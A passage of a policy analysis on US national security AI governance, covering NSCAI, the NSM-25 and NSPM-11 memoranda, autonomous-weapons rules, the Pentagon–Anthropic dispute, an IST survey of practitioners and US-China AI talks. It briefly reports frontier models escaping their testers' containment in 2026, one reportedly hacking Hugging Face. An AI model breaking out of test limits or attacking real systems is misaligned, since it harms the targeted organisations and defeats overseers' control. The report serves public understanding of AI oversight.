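NSCAI was much stricter about nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise their use, and to press Russia and China for the same promise. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such promises, but thought they would still help, because a country that trusts its rivals not to automate their launch systems has less reason to automate its own. This is hard to reconcile with their objection that a ban on autonomous weapons could not be verified. They probably treated the two differently because human authorisation was already American policy, while a ban would have taken away weapons the military wanted. Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in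 November 2024 that humans would keep control of the nuclear decision.

The commissioners were also confident that existing Pentagon procedures would produce safe and reliable autonomous weapons, but that confidence depended partly on tests that did not yet exist. Three chapters later, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* said that traditional testing could not give enough assurance about AI and that agencies lacked common measures of whether a system would perform as intended. It called for "an entirely new type" of testing, continuous monitoring of systems in use, and a senior official for responsible AI in each security agency.

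NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* covers civil liberties. It warns that AI would let agencies combine scattered records, many of them held by private companies, into a detailed picture of a person's movements and behaviour. It calls for more public reporting, stronger oversight, and ways for people to challenge decisions that involved AI. The chapter opens by contrasting American values with "techno-authoritarian governance" abroad, presumably a reference to China. This contrast gives officials who care mostly about competition a reason to care about privacy too, but it sets a low standard, since an American agency could be far more restrained than the Chinese police and still violate the Constitution. The chapter leaves most of the specific limits for others to set.

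### Biden's memorandum

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, turned many similar ideas into orders. Its three objectives were to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to shape international rules.

For the first objective, Biden made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the main point of contact for AI companies. Within 180 days it had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They would also examine whether it could act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models that could. This gave the institute some responsibility for addressing loss of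 control, but it could only advise a company to fix a dangerous model and could not stop its release.

Other agencies received classified work in their own fields:

- The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid tests of models' ability to assist cyberattacks.
- The Energy Department had the same time to seek a way of testing for nuclear and radiological risks, and 180 days to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model.
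- The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to plan classified chemical and biological tests.

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, so the Trump administration inherited nearly all of these deadlines. The institute was ahead of its deadline on frontier models, and by the end of 2024 it had published pre-release tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

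A companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, covered the government's own use of AI. It prohibited agencies outright from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to make the final decision on an asylum claim, or to take humans out of decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons.

Biden allowed agencies to use AI for "high-impact" purposes if they took precautions. These uses included tracking a person in real time by biometric data alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Agencies had to weigh the benefits of such a use against its risks, check data quality, test the system, train and supervise its users, and keep monitoring the results. They could waive these precautions when a critical mission required it.

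The American Civil Liberties Union fairly objected at the time that the rules left agencies largely to police themselves. The agencies judged the risks and granted the waivers. They sent their annual lists of high-impact uses to their heads and the president's national security adviser, but had no duty to publish them.

### Trump's replacement

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June, three days after President Trump's executive order on AI innovation and security. Its policy has four pillars:

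- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- Adaptation: agencies should adapt commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and customise or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- Assurance: AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
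- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain responsible for how their units use it.

Neither memorandum names China in its public text. Biden wrote of "strategic competitors" and "foreign state competitors", and Trump of "adversaries and strategic competitors". Both used those rivals to justify moving quickly, and Biden also ordered measures to speed up AI purchases. But Trump dropped the objective of shaping international rules, and his memorandum asks the State Department only for a strategy to work with allies against threatening foreign AI.

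The testing orders changed more. NSPM-11 covers tests of the systems that agencies use, and exercises in which officials and willing companies attack AI systems to find weaknesses. It does not order tests of frontier models before release, or tests of their nuclear, chemical or biological dangers. Some of that work has continued under other arrangements. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's model in April, and government testers examined Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June. It is less clear what became of the Energy Department's nuclear tests and the planned chemical and biological ones. NSPM-11 also covers control, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but only for AI that the government uses.

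The Framework's prohibited and high-impact categories lapsed along with NSM-25. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for national security systems, consistent with the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules still require minimum precautions for high-impact uses, so the new policy could restore some of Biden's safeguards. Until it does, the accountability pillar is the main public limit in the memorandum, and a ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance adds little to existing law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, makes a similar criticism in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights.

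The new restrictions fall mostly on suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a unit from losing its software during an operation. It would also prevent a developer that discovered a dangerous fault from switching the system off on its own authority. The wording leaves unclear whether a model's refusal of certain requests would mean that its maker can "prevent use".

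Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, including when they work as subcontractors. The Trump White House allows waivers of up to a year to keep such suppliers for essential work, whereas waivers under Biden let agencies skip a safeguard.

### The rules for autonomous weapons

Trump also ordered that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, be updated within 90 days and reviewed annually afterwards. The directive dates from 2012, and the most recent version known to be public is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). That version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials generally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before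 the military fields it.

The directive does not ban anything, although people often describe it as a ban. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Its limits depend on the review process and the meaning of "appropriate", and the Pentagon could change either in a new version without announcing a change of principle.

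Outside experts mostly want tighter definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For those weapons, a new order would be enough to remove the human. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the directive should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under a definition that covers only the drone or missile, a human could formally launch every attack while software made the important choices. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon has already pushed AI-powered systems into large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran.

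The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. It is also unclear whether the memorandum's other 90-day tasks have been completed, or its 120-day tasks, which were due by 3 October. Some of the results may never be public, since they include a classified annex and testing methods that officials may also classify.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been organising for autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

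### Whether safeguards slow adoption

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as shifting priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. NSCAI had argued that the two did not conflict, because if AI systems were often unreliable, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. On this view, testing saves time because it keeps the military from buying tools that its personnel refuse to use.

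Trump's memorandum claims the opposite, that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors continued to field AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had already been blunter, telling the department to accept that the risks of not moving fast enough "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend.

This argument has some merit. The PLA often gave its suppliers three to six months to deliver, and an American lead in models does little for soldiers who are still waiting for approval to use them. But the balance of risks depends on the job. A misaligned drafting assistant may waste a few hours of a clerk's time, while a misaligned targeting system may kill civilians or start a fight that nobody ordered. If the Pentagon followed its own reasoning, it would adopt drafting assistants very quickly and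 targeting systems more slowly.

NSCAI's argument also has a gap, because trust encourages the safeguards that users want, such as protection against a system that fails in the field, but does much less for anyone else. Analysts will trust a surveillance tool that works perfectly, whatever it does to the privacy of the people they watch. Safeguards for those people need a legal or moral justification, because they may take time and bring the agency no benefit.

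### The dispute with Anthropic

The hardest test of these arguments has come from a supplier, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the appeals court's opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth ordered on 9 January that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

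On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon holds that the law determines what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own prohibitions. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It also distrusted Anthropic's continuing control over the model. In the appeals ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

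Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled a kind of domestic surveillance that the law had not been updated to address. NSCAI raised a similar concern in 2021, writing that Congress and the courts would need to assess whether the legal limits on the government's use of personal data, including data from commercial brokers, were still adequate. If those limits are inadequate, allowing "any lawful use" permits much of what the commissioners worried about.

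On weapons, the Pentagon has Directive 3000.09, but that policy bans nothing, and Pentagon leaders have orders to rewrite it. Anthropic's terms are also a weak substitute for law, because the company can change them at any time, as it had already done for national security customers, and voters cannot remove its executives. The dispute is so difficult because Congress has left both questions largely to the Pentagon and its suppliers.

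The courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because the Pentagon used two different legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude was a national security risk.

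On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had become public by early December, so the September ruling stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. A win for Anthropic would settle only whether the Pentagon could label the company a risk. The Pentagon could still choose to buy from suppliers that accept "any lawful use".

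## How practitioners weigh speed, safety and agreement with China

Memoranda and court filings record the positions of a few leaders, but most members of the establishment never publish their views on AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest evidence of what they think, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They answered more than 70 questions, mostly online, and IST offered each of them $150.

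### Who answered

Of the 111 respondents, 87 percent had served in government or still did, for a median of ten years. Almost half of those had worked at the Department of Defense, about a third at the State Department and a fifth in the intelligence agencies. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

The survey respondents are a convenience sample. IST recruited them through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the percentages describe the respondents, not the whole national security establishment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that the sample probably has too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 16 percent who named intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has called for a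 prohibition on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but some people who distrust that campaign may have ignored the invitation.

Two smaller problems affect the answers. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which can favour those listed first. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models and the signing of NSPM-11 came halfway through the survey, so some people answered before these events and others after.

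### What they worry about

Seventy-two percent of respondents named adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the three greatest AI threats to national security. Automated disinformation came next at 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual loss of human agency to AI tied at 39 percent.

It is no surprise that misuse by an adversary came first, because security agencies already know how to handle that kind of danger. The 39 percent for loss of agency is more interesting, because NSCAI's chapter on threats left the subject out five years earlier. Competition clearly matters to the respondents, but they ranked two problems of controlling military AI above it. Their greatest concern was that military AI would speed up decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them, and their second was lethal systems acting without human authorisation. The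 erosion of American technological superiority by adversaries' AI came third.

The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly presents the median as the share of respondents who expect such an event. It also says there would be "no way to regain" control, a condition missing from the main report's description of the event.

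Soon after the survey closed, in July and August 2026, frontier models broke out of the limits that their testers had set and acted against real systems, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. An OpenAI model under evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported incidents in their own tests, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot also escaped containment. AI has therefore arguably operated outside human control already if a temporary escape counts, but not if the loss must be permanent.

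Respondents were less pessimistic about the consequences. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many evidently think people could lose control of an AI system without millions dying.

### The 61 percent headline

IST's most prominent finding is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. The researchers asked respondents how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was by 2050, and how high a risk of catastrophe they would tolerate in exchange for the wealth and power that come from leading in AI. Respondents answered each question by choosing a range of probabilities, and the researchers compared each person's two choices.

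Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 25 people (45 percent) chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and nine (16 percent) chose the same range for both. The headline figure of 61 percent combines these two groups, which total about 34 people, or 31 percent of the full sample. IST's foreword still attributes their view to "a majority of respondents", and the press release gives the 61 percent without saying that it is a share of only 56 people.

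The nine people in the middle are also hard to classify, because someone who estimates the risk at 1 percent and accepts up to 4 percent could choose the same range for both. The other 55 respondents are even harder to classify, because many could not name a limit, and that might mean either that they were seriously concerned or that they disliked the question. Depending on how those 55 would have answered, the true figure for all 111 respondents could be from 31 to 80 percent.

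The question about limits is still the closest the survey comes to testing the competition argument, because respondents had to say how much risk of catastrophe American leadership would be worth. Thirty-five percent would accept only a chance below 1 percent, while 12 percent would accept 20 percent or more. But a respondent whose estimate of the risk is above their limit doesn't necessarily want America to slow down. The estimate covers catastrophes from any source, including Chinese models and terrorists, and someone who mainly fears those could reasonably want American companies to move faster.

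### Speed against safety

When IST asked directly about the trade-off between speed and safety, 38 percent of respondents chose a "balanced" approach, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed towards caution, but among 111 respondents the gap between safety and speed is three or four people. If the sample contains too many people who worry about AI, the wider establishment may well lean towards speed.

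The gap was wider among practitioners with strong views, with 12 percent strongly prioritising safety and only 2 percent strongly prioritising speed, although the Pentagon had judged in its January strategy that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Only 10 percent would put first the development of highly autonomous, general-purpose AI, roughly what the leading companies are building.

"Balanced" is a comfortable answer because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular delay. Two officials could both choose it even if one would hold back a model for three weeks of testing and the other for six months. They would disagree about most of the proposals now before Congress.

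The survey is more informative about specific prohibitions. Respondents could choose which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
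| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support is highest for the prohibition that would constrain the United States least, since human control of nuclear launches is already American policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved similar language in July 2026 but left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The two least popular red lines, which resemble the terms Anthropic refused to drop, still won narrow majorities. The 56 percent are not necessarily rejecting NSCAI's position, however, since the commission also wanted a human to authorise the use of such weapons.

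Respondents had more confidence in technical measures against catastrophe than in international coordination. In the report's summary of the policy results, 79 percent had confidence in testing and evaluation, 74 percent in technical safeguards, 71 percent in operational governance and 44 percent in international coordination. The detailed finding gives lower figures for testing (74 percent) and technical safeguards (69 percent), but testing still ranks first and international coordination last. The report doesn't explain the difference, though the higher figures may leave out people who answered "unsure".

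### The case for and against bargaining

Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent were opposed. This is compatible with their low opinion of international coordination, because a person can want a treaty and still doubt that it would work. Several respondents who answered "other" questioned whether anyone could design or enforce such an agreement.

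Practitioners doubt agreements with China mainly because compliance would be hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a drone that chooses its own targets may look the same as one that waits for an operator, and a software update can turn one into the other. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence raised this objection to a ban on autonomous weapons. It applies at least as strongly to limits on frontier models, which companies can train in ordinary-looking data centres.

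There is also little trust between the two countries. Washington has accused Chinese companies of using smuggled chips and copying American models, and CNAS saw little prospect of cooperation even where it would help both sides. Because China is about six to nine months behind, an equal freeze on frontier models would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would have little reason to agree unless it received something in return. The obvious request is chips, the concession most of the establishment least wants to make.

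The argument for bargaining starts with agreements that both countries would want to keep anyway. Neither government gains if faulty software starts a nuclear war. The 42 respondents who answered IST's optional questions on nuclear weapons most feared accidental use, for example after a false warning. Of this group, 72 percent favoured confidence-building measures on AI, such as sharing information about its role in nuclear command, and only 26 percent wanted to rely on informal norms alone.

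The summer's incidents strengthen this argument, because both American and Chinese models escaped their limits. If an American model broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for a US government operation. A prompt warning from Washington might prevent retaliation. China could likewise warn the US if one of its models attacked an American company.

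Former US officials have argued that discussing AI safety with China would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Beijing would presumably learn about American ones too, so the benefit depends on which country has more to hide and how carefully each side's officials speak.

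The difficulty of verification is therefore a strong objection to limits on what AI developers may build, but a weak one to warnings about accidents. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies addressed the harder problem, limits on development, in an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately, which implies that those tools are not yet ready.

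### From a nuclear statement to an alert channel

In 2021, NSCAI proposed a dialogue in which the US and Chinese governments would look for joint projects on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and raise a limited set of concerns about particular uses of technology. The commissioners hoped this would build relationships and procedures. They did not propose using the dialogue to negotiate limits on AI development.

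In the first notable agreement, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had until then resisted saying so publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A few weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that Washington should be willing to talk with Beijing to understand the risks better and "counter misperceptions", as Liang reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024).

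The statement provides for no inspections or penalties. It also sets no limit on how much AI may shape the warnings and advice that reach a president, which is where many of IST's nuclear respondents saw the danger. A leader could comply with the agreement while deciding within a few minutes, using only information from a faulty AI system.

Trump has since gone further than Biden in setting up regular talks. He and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety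 channel* (2026).

The talks are linked to trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been their main American spokesman, and China's commerce ministry announced the first session. Trade officials meet often, which helps keep the talks going, but the link is also a weakness because a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them. A serious AI incident would probably require cyber and military specialists within hours.

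Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials may end up recommending tests to China that their own president's memorandum, NSPM-11, does not order. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that nothing in the dialogue commits either country to slow down.

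The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new controls on renting advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first wording would rule out a drone that picks its own target, but the second, narrower wording would probably allow it, along with most of what the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command might do.

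For now, the reported agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI is best treated as an American description of a conversation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no agreement on military AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

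The alert channel is more promising because it needs little trust, but it too lacks important details. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Incidents usually begin inside companies, so the channel can work only if companies report them quickly to their governments and those governments are willing to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival. It is unclear whether the separate AI session promised for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts to settle.
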